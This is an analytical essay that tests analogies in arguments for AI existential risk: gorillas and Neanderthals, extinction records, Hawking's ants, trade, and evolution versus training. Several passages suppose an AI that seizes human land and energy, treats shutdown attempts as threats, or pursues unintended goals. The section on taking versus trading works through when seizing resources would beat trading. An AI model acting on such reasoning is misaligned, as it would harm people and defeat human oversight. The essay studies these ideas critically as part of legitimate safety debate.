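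Reviewers have looked for reasons to justify so large a difference. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that alignment comes in degrees, and that a system whose goals are not quite what its makers intended would not necessarily try to take over. Grace makes the same point about the region of acceptable values. The book's examples of strange goals are better evidence that training could go catastrophically wrong than that it would. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, thought the argument depended on an abrupt jump in capability that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer defended at any length. If progress is gradual, engineers can learn from the failures of systems that are dangerous but can still be stopped.

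Yudkowsky and Soares answer that however gradually AI capabilities grow, some system will be the first one able to defeat humanity, and a method that worked on its predecessors may fail on it. They are right that it may fail, but failure would be nearly certain only if that system differed from its predecessors in ways that engineers could neither notice nor prepare for. Such differences are less likely after a small step up in capability than after a large one.

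## Species driven extinct by humans

People who argue that advanced AI could overpower humanity often begin with what humanity has done to other animals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem. He writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have no future beyond the one people allow them (*Human Compatible*, 2019, quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*). Russell does not want humanity to be in the same position with machines. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that intelligence gives people power over other species, so once they build systems more intelligent than themselves, they will have to keep control, forever, of something more powerful than they are.

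The AI researcher Richard Ngo called this the second species argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), because it ends with humanity as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* has a version in three steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because of superior cognitive abilities.
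2. So if another "species" appears with abilities superior to ours, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
3. AI will become that species.

David Krueger, another AI researcher, has similarly said that human cognition let people outcompete other species. When Carlsmith has only two sentences to explain the risk, he often uses a version of this argument ("Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans"), though he admits it is "very far from airtight logic".

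Only the first step is about animals, and it concerns power. The claim that the future would lose most of its value also needs a premise about goals. Gorillas suffered because clever humans wanted timber, farmland and meat, and equally clever humans who wanted none of these things would have done them little harm. Ngo's own version uses two premises from the central argument for extinction, that AIs will pursue goals and that those goals will conflict with human ones. He adds that such AIs would gain control of humanity's future, which is the step the comparison with animals mainly bears on. He claims there is a significant chance of all this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

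Both gorilla species are also still alive, though critically endangered, and conservationists have helped mountain gorillas, a subspecies, increase to just over 1,000. The gorilla problem is therefore an argument about disempowerment, and an argument about extinction needs examples of animals that humans have wiped out.

### Five centuries of records

*Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes research by the biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens on 912 plant and animal species that died out over the past 500 years. Most lived only on islands, where the usual cause was an invasive species, such as the rats, pigs and goats that people brought with them. On continents the main cause was habitat loss. Extinction rates in plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) peaked about a century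 ago and have fallen since, partly because of conservation. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) adds that nearly two-thirds of the 912 were island species, that almost a quarter of those island species were from Hawaii, and that three-quarters of the continental extinctions happened in rivers and lakes.

Fernández-Palacios (2021) explains that many island species, living without predators, had lost their defences and come to lay fewer eggs, which left them helpless when predators arrived. He counts at least 800 documented island extinctions since about 1500, well above Saban and Wiens's count, and says many others occurred after people first settled the islands in prehistoric times.

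Humans have made extinction more common, but they have ended only a small share of the species they live among. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found 989 extinct species among the 163,022 assessed by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species. That is about 0.6%, or roughly 12 extinctions a year for every million species over 500 years. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* cites much higher estimates, of 150 to 260, against a natural background rate of 0.1 to 1. Even a rate of 12 is at least twelve times the background rate.

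The share of species driven extinct by humans could rise. Artensterben's *2026* (2026), an account of the July 2026 update to the Red List, reports that 49,505 of the 175,909 species assessed so far, or 28%, are threatened. More than nine-tenths of known plants and animals have not been formally assessed.

Wiens warns against extrapolating from past extinctions. They poorly predict which groups of animals and plants are in danger now, because the causes have changed from rats on islands to habitat destruction on continents. If the record is an unreliable guide to what humans will do to other species in the coming century, it is even less reliable for predicting what AI would do to humans.

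### The large animals of the ice age

Humanity's most destructive period may have come before extinctions were recorded. In 2004 Anthony Barnosky and colleagues reported that more than 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of animals weighing over 44 kilograms lived on the continents 50,000 years ago, and that at least 97 of them had disappeared by 10,000 years ago. The losses included mammoths, ground sloths and, in Australia, the rhinoceros-sized marsupial *Diprotodon*.

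The geologist Paul Martin blamed human hunters for the extinction of large animals around the end of the last ice age, a theory known as overkill. Many of the losses followed the arrival of people, at different dates on different continents, and earlier swings between cold and warm periods had not caused comparable losses. The clearest case is New Zealand, where the moa, giant flightless birds, vanished within about two centuries of the first Polynesian settlement, around 1300, too late for the end of the ice age to be a cause. But Donald Grayson and David Meltzer found convincing evidence of killing or butchering by people for only five of the more than thirty genera of large mammals that North America lost, and many of those losses came during a drastic change in climate. Many researchers now think that hunting and climate worked together, in proportions that varied from place to place.

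The overkill theory doesn't require hunters to have been especially deadly. John Alroy's 2001 simulation of the North American case assumed slow human population growth, random hunting and a low limit on hunting effort, and it correctly predicted the fate of 32 of 41 prey species. Large mammals breed slowly, so a few extra deaths each year can push a population into decline, and the decline may take so many generations that nobody notices it. Humans are also large, slow-breeding mammals, although there are now over eight billion of them.

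### Where intelligence did the work

Of the ways humans have driven species extinct, hunting depended most directly on intelligence. A person cannot outrun a horse or outfight a mammoth, so hunters relied on weapons, planning and cooperation. They wanted meat, hides or horn, and would have been better off if the animals had lasted. Russian fur hunters in the Bering Sea lived off Steller's sea cow, an enormous relative of the manatee, and killed the last one by about 1768, 27 years after European naturalists discovered the species. Humans have less often meant to wipe out a species, but Tasmania's government paid bounties for dead thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers accused of killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936.

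Extinctions caused by habitat destruction are usually side effects. Artensterben describes the long-spine bream, a fish that disappeared in the early twentieth century when people drained a lake in Turkey and wetlands in Syria. A freshwater snail known from a single place near Barcelona probably lost its habitat to the port, industry and construction for the 1992 Olympics. Human intelligence made these projects possible, but nobody used it against the fish or the snail, and the planners may never have heard of either species.

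Human intelligence played the smallest part in extinctions caused by introduced species. People carried rats, cats and foxes to new places by ship, and the animals did the killing. Australia has lost more than 40 mammal species since European settlement, and introduced cats and foxes are among the main causes. Foxes are not obviously much cleverer than the small marsupials they eat. Peh and Bird acknowledge in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* that biologists disagree about how much introduced species contribute to extinctions, because other pressures are often at work too. In Lake Victoria, for example, around 300 cichlid fish species were lost to a combination of overfishing, pollution and the introduced Nile perch.

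Most recorded extinctions took place on islands, where the victims mostly lost to species no cleverer than themselves, such as rats, that humans had carried there. This fits poorly with the usual version of the second species argument, in which a cleverer species beats a duller one. AI might resemble the rat more than the human, because people would bring it, for their own reasons, into institutions that had never needed defences against anything like it. This comparison is no more reassuring than Russell's, but it makes intelligence less important and the lack of defences more important.

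Small ranges explain many of the extinctions humans have caused, but widespread species can be wiped out by accident too, as the Rocky Mountain locust appears to have been. In the 1870s its swarms covered much of the American West, and farmers tried and failed to destroy it. By the early 1900s it had disappeared. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood argues that between outbreaks the locust retreated to a few river valleys in the mountains, where settlers ploughed and irrigated the ground that held its eggs. If he is right, settlers unintentionally wiped out an enormous population because it depended on a few small places. Humans aren't tied to a few small places in this way, but they all depend on harvests and a breathable atmosphere.

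### The objections in *Noema*, and a reply

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a *Noema* essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, rejects the comparison, denying that superior intelligence decides which species survive. Humans have driven less intelligent species extinct, but the researchers know of no other animal that has done so, and they point out that less intelligent organisms have driven more intelligent ones extinct. Their example is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, which may have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species. On one account, the deep roots of the first forests broke up rock and released nutrients, which washed into the sea and fed algae, and the decaying algae then used up the oxygen in the water.

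The Devonian case is uncertain, because geologists also have other explanations. A living fungus makes the same point with better evidence. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues attributed the presumed extinction of 90 species of frogs and other amphibians to chytrid fungi, which infect the animals' skin and have no brain at all. (People helped to spread these fungi through the trade in live animals, so human transport was important here too.)

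Examples like the deadly fungus show that a species can cause an extinction without being more intelligent than its victims. They are not evidence against the claim the second species argument needs, which is that a large enough advantage in intelligence can bring the power to cause an extinction. If anything, they suggest that an AI system might do terrible damage without being very clever.

Richards and colleagues also object to the idea that species fight for the top place. They say that species depend on one another and that cooperation often evolves. In their account, one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the climate or the other species' surroundings. They argue that none of these fits current AI, because people supply its resources and control its effect on the climate, and it can't physically hunt anyone.

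This objection is mostly right about present systems, and the words "as it stands" limit it to them. Russell and Ngo worry about systems that don't exist yet. Richards and colleagues agree that things could change if machines ran the entire economy, from mines to chip factories, but they think this is a long way off. Their three mechanisms also leave out how people did most of their damage on islands, which was by releasing other animals. The list covers a fox that hunts or a goat that strips vegetation, but not the people who released them.

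One reply to the essay notes that humans are weaker than rhinos and have nothing against them, yet demand for rhino horn led poachers to nearly wipe them out. People could do this because they can make weapons, track animals and build vehicles to follow them. The reply grants that intelligence has not usually decided which species survive, but argues that this is because animals differ too little in intelligence for it to outweigh other advantages. On this view, if humans were only 5% more intelligent than rhinos, or even 500%, they might not be able to threaten them. The gap between humans and other animals is far larger, and a superintelligence might exceed humans by a similar margin.

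That is a reasonable explanation of why humans are the only example. The percentages mean little, however, because nobody has a scale for measuring them. The rhino is also a strange choice to illustrate extinction, since all five species survive. Humans had the same advantage in intelligence when hunters reduced the southern white rhino to fewer than a hundred animals by about 1900 as when conservationists later brought it back to many thousands.

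### Testing the other differences

A difference between the two cases weakens the analogy if it is a reason to think humans would not go extinct as those animals did. Other differences only limit what someone can conclude from the analogy.

Human power may come from accumulated culture and not from individual intelligence. The timing of extinctions supports this. Human brains have hardly changed in size for well over a hundred thousand years, but recorded extinctions rose steeply only in the nineteenth century, when there were many more people, with better ships, guns and ploughs. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861 at a place where the Yandruwandha people lived well. Burke and Wills gathered nardoo, a plant the Yandruwandha also gathered, but didn't know how to prepare it safely,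 which the Yandruwandha had learned over generations.

This is Katja Grace's point about the Stone Age genius, and here too it weakens the argument much more for one clever machine than for many. Ngo already allows for culture. He says that human intelligence matters because it lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and that AIs will become better at the tasks by which humans maintain control.

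His wording also helps with AI Impacts' objection that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term. A calculator is better than any human at sums, but this gives it no control over people. An AI system would have to be better at the abilities that bring control, such as strategy, persuasion and engineering, and the comparison with animals doesn't show exactly which abilities those are.

Another objection is that intelligence and dominance don't generally go together. Elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but don't dominate them, and AI Impacts notes that insects live almost everywhere without being very clever. This weakens the argument, because its first step seems to rely on a general rule, and without that rule there is only the example of a single unusually powerful species. A defender can say that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, perhaps the point where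 a species can accumulate technology. That may be true, but a threshold inferred from one species is little evidence of whether there is another above it.

Most species have survived humans, which limits the analogy but doesn't damage its main point, because humans still drove others, such as the sea cow, extinct. Survival is also a low standard, since extinction figures count a declining species as a survivor. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reports that more than half of all bird species are in decline.

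People also protect other species, sometimes successfully. Penny Langhammer and colleagues reviewed 665 conservation trials and found that two-thirds of the measures improved biodiversity or slowed its loss, according to Mongabay. In Australia, foxes and cats had reduced the numbat, a small marsupial that eats termites, to about 300 animals by the end of the 1970s. After people controlled the predators, built fenced reserves and bred numbats in captivity, the number rose to between 2,000 and 3,000, according to Artensterben.

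The numbat's recovery shows that a more capable species need not destroy a less capable one, even when it easily can. But conservation depends on some humans caring about numbats and being able to help them. An AI system would need a similar concern for people, and the success of conservation is no evidence that it would have one. It might learn this concern from human writing, which contains plenty of affection for animals. Even with human help, numbats occupy about 0.04% of their original range, and they live where people have decided to make room for them. Someone who worries about AI disempowering humanity could therefore cite the numbat's recovery as an example of what they fear.

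The difference that most weakens the analogy is that no animal designed humans, tested early versions of them or had the option of stopping. AI companies choose the data and the training, examine the results and can withdraw a system that behaves badly, at least while it is too weak to prevent this. They also train AI systems to be useful to people, whereas human desires evolved with no regard for the welfare of gorillas. These differences give a real reason to expect a different outcome.

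Russell takes the difference seriously. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he says that people might live alongside advanced AI permanently, and even benefit from it, if they learn to design it to be safe from the start. He fears they won't learn in time because, as he argues in *If We Succeed*, people cannot state their preferences completely and correctly, so a highly competent machine with a fixed objective will pursue something they did not quite mean. He may be right, but this is an argument about engineering, and the comparison with gorillas doesn't support it.

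### Neanderthals instead of gorillas

The extinction of other human species is an alternative basis for the analogy. A hundred thousand years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with at least four others: the Neanderthals of Europe and western Asia, the Denisovans further east, and the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis* on islands in South-East Asia. All of them are now extinct. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe.

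Nobody knows how much modern humans contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered and sometimes inbred groups, and the climate was unstable, both of which may have played a part. They also interbred with modern humans, and most people outside Africa get between 1% and 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Their brains were about as large as ours, and archaeologists disagree about whether they were less intelligent than modern humans.

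If Neanderthals did lose out to modern humans, a small disadvantage could have been enough. In 1989 the anthropologist Ezra Zubrow modelled two neighbouring populations and found that a difference of about 2% in mortality could eliminate the Neanderthals in around 30 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Small disadvantages compound when two populations live on the same resources. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed in 2017 that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals even if neither had an advantage, because modern humans kept arriving from Africa while no new Neanderthals came from elsewhere.

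These models undermine the claim, made in the reply to the *Noema* essay, that only a very large gap in intelligence matters. A species may need a large gap to dominate animals that live quite differently from itself, but a small advantage may be enough against a close competitor.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the comparison chosen. The figures below cover different periods, and the last row counts species while the others count genera, but the figures differ so much that matching them more carefully would not remove the difference.

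| Group compared with humanity | Period | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plant genera with assessed species | Past 500 years | 0.17% |
| Arthropod genera with assessed species | Past 500 years | 0.32% |
| Bird genera, and likewise mammal genera | Past 500 years | 1.6% |
| Genera of large continental animals | 50,000 to 10,000 years ago | Nearly two-thirds |
| Other known human species | Past 100,000 years | 100% |

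People can get a low base rate of extinction by comparing humans to plants or a high one by comparing them to Neanderthals, and neither comparison is absurd. Humans are abundant and widespread, unlike most of the species that have died out, but they are also large animals that breed slowly, and they would be the nearest competitors of any machine built to do human work.

Any reason to prefer one row of the table would have to come from how the extinction happened. Neanderthals and modern humans needed the same game and shelter. An AI system doesn't need game, but it does need energy, metals and land for its data centres, which people also want. The more its needs overlap with human ones, and the less it gains from keeping people alive, the better the Neanderthal comparison fits. A system that wanted little that people need would relate to them more as people relate to most beetles. The extinction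 record can't be used to predict which kind of system companies will build.

Calling AI a "species" can also mislead, because AI systems don't breed or inherit a common nature. They might have many different goals, and some might side with humanity. But diversity alone would be weak protection. Humans have spent much of their history fighting one another, and they still drove the moa extinct.

The sea cow and the long-spine bream show that a more capable species can drive another extinct without hating it or meaning to, so human extinction would not require a malevolent machine. These cases don't show that AI would relate to people as one species relates to another, and they can't be used to estimate a probability, because the base rates range from 0.17% to 100%.

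## Humans and ants

In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions about AI from Reddit users. A teacher asked how to talk to students who picture an evil machine like those in the *Terminator* films. Hawking replied that the danger is competence, not malice. You are probably not an "evil ant-hater who steps on ants out of malice", he wrote, but if you run a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the valley you are about to flood, "too bad for the ants". He did not want humanity to be in the position of those ants. Max Tegmark reprinted the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015) for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he helped found that is concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

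Gorillas and Neanderthals competed with people for land or game, but the ants in Hawking's example are merely in the way.

### Where the comparison came from

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, used the dam and the anthill about nine months before Hawking did. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, was answering a question about machines that think, which the website Edge had put to nearly 200 scientists and writers. He listed bad arguments he kept hearing, including that AI isn't intrinsically malevolent. He agreed that it isn't, but said its goals might one day clash with ours, and that people who don't hate ants will still build a hydroelectric dam where there is an anthill. Boing Boing's *Very big thinkers ponder* (2015) linked to the answers on 21 January, and MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* also dates them to that month.

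He told a longer version, with "green energy" and an "evil ant-killer", in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, in Scientific American's October issue. Hawking sat on the scientific advisory board of Tegmark's institute, so he may well have got the example from him. The passage appeared again, almost word for word, in Hawking's posthumous book *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), which the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* quotes at length. That probably helps explain why people usually credit Hawking with the example.

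An older version of the analogy doesn't involve a dam. In "Omens", Ross Andersen's essay for Aeon, the AI researcher Daniel Dewey said that a superintelligence might tear up the Earth to make solar panels without considering people, just as builders don't consider root systems or ant colonies. Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013) recommended the essay on 27 February 2013, so Dewey's remark predates Tegmark's by at least 22 months.

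The comparison is much older than worries about AI. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), a soldier who has seen the Martians rout the British army says that ants build their cities and fight their wars "until the men want them out of the way".

### Power, indifference and a shared valley

In the anthill story, the ants drown because the engineers are vastly more powerful than they are, don't care about them, and need the valley where they live. All three conditions are necessary. If the ants could sabotage a dam, the engineers would have to take them into account. If the engineers cared about the ants, they might move the nest. And if the nest were above the waterline, the dam wouldn't flood it, however powerful and callous the engineers were.

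People often say that a machine would have to hate us, or at least be conscious, to be dangerous. The ant story answers the point about hatred well, because the engineers bear the ants no ill will. It is less useful on consciousness, because the engineers are conscious themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* has a better example for that, a heat-seeking missile. The missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to the person it is chasing, who would not be comforted by the thought that machines have no inner life.

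None of this is evidence that an AI system would be indifferent to people, because Hawking made the engineers in his story indifferent. The reasons for expecting an AI's goals to go wrong come from how companies train these systems. Those reasons support a weaker conclusion than indifference, since a system could have many goals its makers did not intend and still have some regard for people. Bostrom told Andersen that it is best to think of an AI as "something strong, but indifferent", like a hurricane, though an AI system, unlike a hurricane, is trained.

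The story also depends on the AI's projects needing what people need. A biologist challenged Hawking on this point in the Reddit session. The biologist wrote that living things take over as much as they can because billions of years of selection have favoured those that reproduce the most, and that there is no reason to suppose an AI would want to reproduce at all. Hawking agreed that a designed machine could in principle have any goal, but he appealed to instrumental convergence and warned that an AI's drive to gain resources could cause problems for "humans whose resources get taken away".

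His answer explains why an AI might want more, but not why it would want the things that keep people alive. Unlike a dam, which has to go in a valley, a data centre can go in a desert. Conflict is likely only if the AI's projects grow so large that the convenient sites run out, or if taking what people already have (power stations, mines, ports) is quicker than building new ones.

Humans are also in a worse position than ants because they could threaten an AI system. People could switch it off or build a second one, at least for a while, whereas ants can't do either to a dam. The institute imagines a superintelligence that wrecks ecosystems as a side effect of a vast engineering project. It would no longer be indifferent to people once it came to treat their attempts to stop it as a threat.

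### The ants are still here

Humans have flooded, ploughed and paved over anthills for thousands of years without getting rid of ants. In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022) estimated that 20 quadrillion ants (20 followed by 15 zeros) are alive, or about two and a half million for each person. They called the estimate conservative. They also calculated that ants together outweigh all wild birds and mammals and weigh about a fifth as much as humanity.

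The figure is rough because it scales up counts of ground-dwelling ants from about 26,800 square metres of leaf litter, less than four football pitches, to whole regions of the planet. Fayle and Klimes (2022), who explain this in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, still think it a great improvement on earlier estimates.

The estimate is also a single count, so it can't be used to tell whether ants are doing well or badly under human rule. *Earth harbours 20,000,000,000,000,000 ants* (2022), an article by the researchers who made the estimate, offers it as a baseline for later work and warns that insect numbers in general are falling. The decline is not the same everywhere. *Stability in the face of global decline*, a 20-year study of insects, spiders and their relatives in the native forests of the Azores, found little sign of decline there.

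The survival of ants is only a little reassuring, because they don't owe it to human restraint. The red imported fire ant reached Alabama from South America in the 1930s, and from 1957 the US Department of Agriculture tried to eradicate it by dropping pesticides from aircraft over millions of acres. The ant kept spreading, and the biologist E. O. Wilson called the campaign "the Vietnam of entomology". Fire ants survived because they are tiny, live underground, and have queens that can lay over a thousand eggs a day. Humans, by contrast, are large and easy to find, they breed slowly, and most of them depend on farms and power grids that they could not quickly replace.

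Ants are a family with more than 15,000 named species and subspecies, while humanity is a single species. The fair comparison would be with one ant species, and people could easily have wiped out a species that lived in only one valley without ever learning that it existed.

Still, humans, like ants, live in large numbers on every continent except Antarctica and can cope with a wide range of climates, so a project that destroyed one region would leave most people alive. If an AI flooded one inhabited valley after another, billions could die without humanity going extinct. Hawking's story is about a reservoir flooding an anthill, both of which are local, so it would describe extinction only if the reservoir covered the whole Earth.

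### Why people don't trade with ants

Some people expect a powerful AI to trade with humanity instead of killing it. The usual retort is that humans don't trade with ants, and people assume this is because ants have nothing to offer, or nothing that humans couldn't simply take. Grace (2023), in "We Don't Trade with Ants", thinks this reason is wrong. Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue into cracks, looking for leaks behind walls and chasing other insects off crops. Humans can't force them to do it, and as Grace puts it, the most we can do is kill them and take their dirt.

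Grace also estimates a daily wage for ants that clean a small cafeteria floor. An ant eats roughly 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms of food, which costs around $3 if the ants will accept sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in perhaps three weeks, or about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that the crumbs on the floor weigh less than 50 grams. The ants could therefore keep it clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. This estimate rests on several guesses, and $5 also buys nearly nine minutes of the cleaner's time, which might be enough for a small floor. But Grace chose the cafeteria as a job where ants have little advantage over people, and they would be far better value for work inside a drainpipe.

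According to Grace, we can't make a deal with ants because we can't tell them what we want or promise them anything in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a bargain they made five minutes earlier. Even a very crude message would help both sides a lot. If we could tell the ants in a kitchen that they would get honey in the garden if they left and poison if they stayed, we would not have to kill them. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they don't face this barrier.

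Birds called honeyguides are good evidence for her view. In parts of Africa they lead people to wild bees' nests, the people take the honey, and the birds eat the leftover wax. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues reported in 2016 that when honey-hunters in Mozambique used their traditional call, the chance of finding a nest with a bird's help rose from 17% to 54%. Honeyguides are much less intelligent than humans, yet the two cooperate because each can signal to the other and each has something the other wants.

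Grace concedes that the second condition may fail, because ants can do things that people can't, while AI systems will probably eventually be able to do everything people can. She thinks this could take some time, and that humans might remain useful for some niche tasks until then. She also points out that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way. But an AI that told people to get out of the way and spared those who obeyed would still have disempowered humanity.

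### When taking pays better than trading

Economists have a well-known reason to think that humans could be worth trading with even if AI were better at everything. The theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817, says that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing every good, as long as their relative costs differ. Suppose an AI and a person both make designs and parts, at these rates:

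| | Designs per hour | Or parts per hour | What one part costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 design |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 design |

The AI is a hundred times better at designs and ten times better at parts. But each part it makes takes time in which it could have made a whole design, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design per part. So the person should make parts and trade them for designs. Suppose they trade two parts for each design. The person works for an hour and trades 10 parts for 5 designs, instead of making a single design alone. The AI could have made 5 parts instead of those 5 designs, so receiving 10 leaves it 5 parts better off. If it gave barely more than one design for the 10 parts, the least the person would accept, it would gain almost 9 parts.

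Now suppose that the land and energy that keep the person alive could instead run a machine making 20 parts an hour. The AI would gain 20 parts an hour by taking them and at most 9 by trading, so it would do better to take them even if the person worked for nothing. This doesn't contradict Ricardo. He assumed that each party keeps its own resources whether or not they trade, so his theory doesn't show that a strong party gains more from trade than from robbery.

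The figure of 20 is invented, but a real one could be much more lopsided. Farming takes up about 4.8 billion hectares, or 0.6 hectares per person. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, while solar panels on 0.6 hectares would produce about 60,000 watts on average, assuming a modest 10 watts per square metre. Much of that land is poor pasture, and an AI would have little reason to use it while deserts were still empty. Once it did have a reason, hardly any human work would earn enough to cover the rent on the land needed to feed the worker.

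Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plough, but tractors did the work for less than the cost of feeding them. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he says that comparative advantage, Ricardo's theory of trade, did not keep horses from being sent to glue factories.

Seizing the person's resources could also use up some of the AI's own. If it took 1,000 parts, the AI in the example would recover them within about four days, since it gains 11 more parts an hour than under the best trade. A risk of losing would matter much more. The AI's output is about 109 parts an hour if it trades and 120 if it takes the resources, so if it cares only about its average output, a 10% chance of being destroyed in the attempt is enough to make trading the better choice. On these numbers,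 the person is safe as long as he can fight back, and comparative advantage has little to do with his safety.

AI systems might also respect human property because they would want secure property and reliable contracts among themselves. But people have often enforced such rules for one group and not for another. The Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and a long history of trade and treaties with the United States. After prospectors found gold on and near their land in Georgia, the state pressed to have them removed, and in 1838 soldiers forced them west. Thousands died. A failure to communicate can't explain the removal, and American citizens continued to honour contracts with one another.

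### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky's essay "The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight" (2024) replies to the common argument that a superintelligence could leave the Earth alone because there is so much more matter and energy elsewhere. He imagines machines that surround the Sun to collect its light. The Earth would go dark and freeze unless they left a gap for it. In the ant analogy, this corresponds to a flood that covers the whole planet.

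The gap would let through only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output, because Earth fills that fraction of the sky as seen from the Sun. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault would not notice the loss, but he still would not send you the money. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence likewise would not give up even this much energy for people it did not care about. It would have a use for the energy, and the training that makes a system good at hard problems is unlikely to make one that stops once it has plenty.

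Arnault is a good example of why wealth alone doesn't make anyone generous. But he has a reason to refuse that a superintelligence would not have. Giving $77 to everyone who could ask would take more than $600 billion, while a superintelligence would have to spare only one planet. Arnault also spends money on things he cares about. In 2019 his family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame.

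Yudkowsky's critics answer him in roughly this way. Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, and Paul Christiano have argued that if sparing humanity would take so little of an AI's resources, the AI would need to care about it only very slightly. They think a system that learned from human writing, and that people trained to be helpful, might well keep some trace of concern for those people rather than be purely indifferent, even if most of its goals were alien. They accept that a great many people could still die during an AI takeover.

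Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's concern for humans would have to be of exactly the right kind to protect them. A system with a weak preference for something human-like might satisfy it with fewer resources if it didn't use living humans, perhaps with a recording or with creatures it liked better. This is a fair objection to anyone confident that AI would spare humanity, but it doesn't justify confidence that AI wouldn't, because nobody knows which weak preferences training produces.

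The estimate of how much an AI would give up by sparing people may also be wrong. It assumes the AI already controls the whole solar system, but any AI would have to start on Earth, where people hold most of the good land and nearly all the power stations. Leaving people alone at that stage might slow the AI down or give them time to build a rival. If sparing them took 1% of its resources, the AI would have to care about them roughly 20 million times as much as the estimate implies.

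The snail darter, a fish a few inches long, was a real case of a small animal in the way of a dam. In 1973 a biologist found it in the stretch of the Little Tennessee River that the Tellico Dam was going to flood. The US Supreme Court stopped the dam in 1978, when it was nearly finished, because a law protected endangered species. Congress exempted the dam the next year, and the valley was under water within months. But biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, where they bred, and in 2022 the government took the snail darter off the list of threatened species. Americans cared enough about the fish to pay for moving some of them, though not enough to give up the dam.

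Like Hawking's ants, the snail darter was far less powerful than the people who wanted to flood its valley, but it survived because the people involved were not quite indifferent to it. The anthill example shows that something can be destroyed by those who wish it no harm, so it is wrong to claim that AI must become evil before it can kill us. But Hawking could just as easily have used the fish as his example. We can't tell from either case which one AI will resemble, because that depends on how much a future system will care about people and how much it would have to give up to spare them.

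## Evolution, wishes, nuclear weapons and electricity as comparisons

The comparisons with gorillas and ants don't show how much an AI system would care about people, which depends on how its makers train it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare that training to natural selection, and they base much of their argument that AI would have the wrong goals on this comparison.

Natural selection favours genes whose carriers leave more descendants, or help relatives who share those genes to leave more. Biologists call this kind of success "inclusive genetic fitness". Natural selection produced humans, but hardly any humans care about fitness for its own sake. People use contraception, and few men try to father hundreds of children through sperm banks. People want sex, sweet food and company, which tended to lead to descendants for most of the human past, and they still want these things when no descendants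 are likely to result.

Yudkowsky imagines an alien who learns that early humans evolved to crave energy-rich foods. *And it was surprisingly good* explains that the alien would expect their descendants to want bear fat covered with honey and salt flakes, and would not think of ice cream. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the moral that knowing how a mind evolved, or what data it trained on, is little help in predicting what it will want in other circumstances. A company might likewise train a system to be helpful and end up with one that has some other drive, which happened to produce helpful answers during training. Once the system was more capable, it could find ways to satisfy that drive without helping anybody.

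### Changing genes and changing weights

An animal's genes guide the growth of its brain and determine some of what feels good or bad to it. The animal learns from experience all its life, but what it learns dies with it unless others have picked it up. Natural selection changes only the genes, which become more common if the animal leaves more descendants than its rivals.

AI companies train neural networks with a method called gradient descent, which changes the network itself. A neural network is an enormous calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The training program gives the network a batch of text, has it predict each next word, and measures how wrong the predictions were. For every weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the error and moves on to the next batch.

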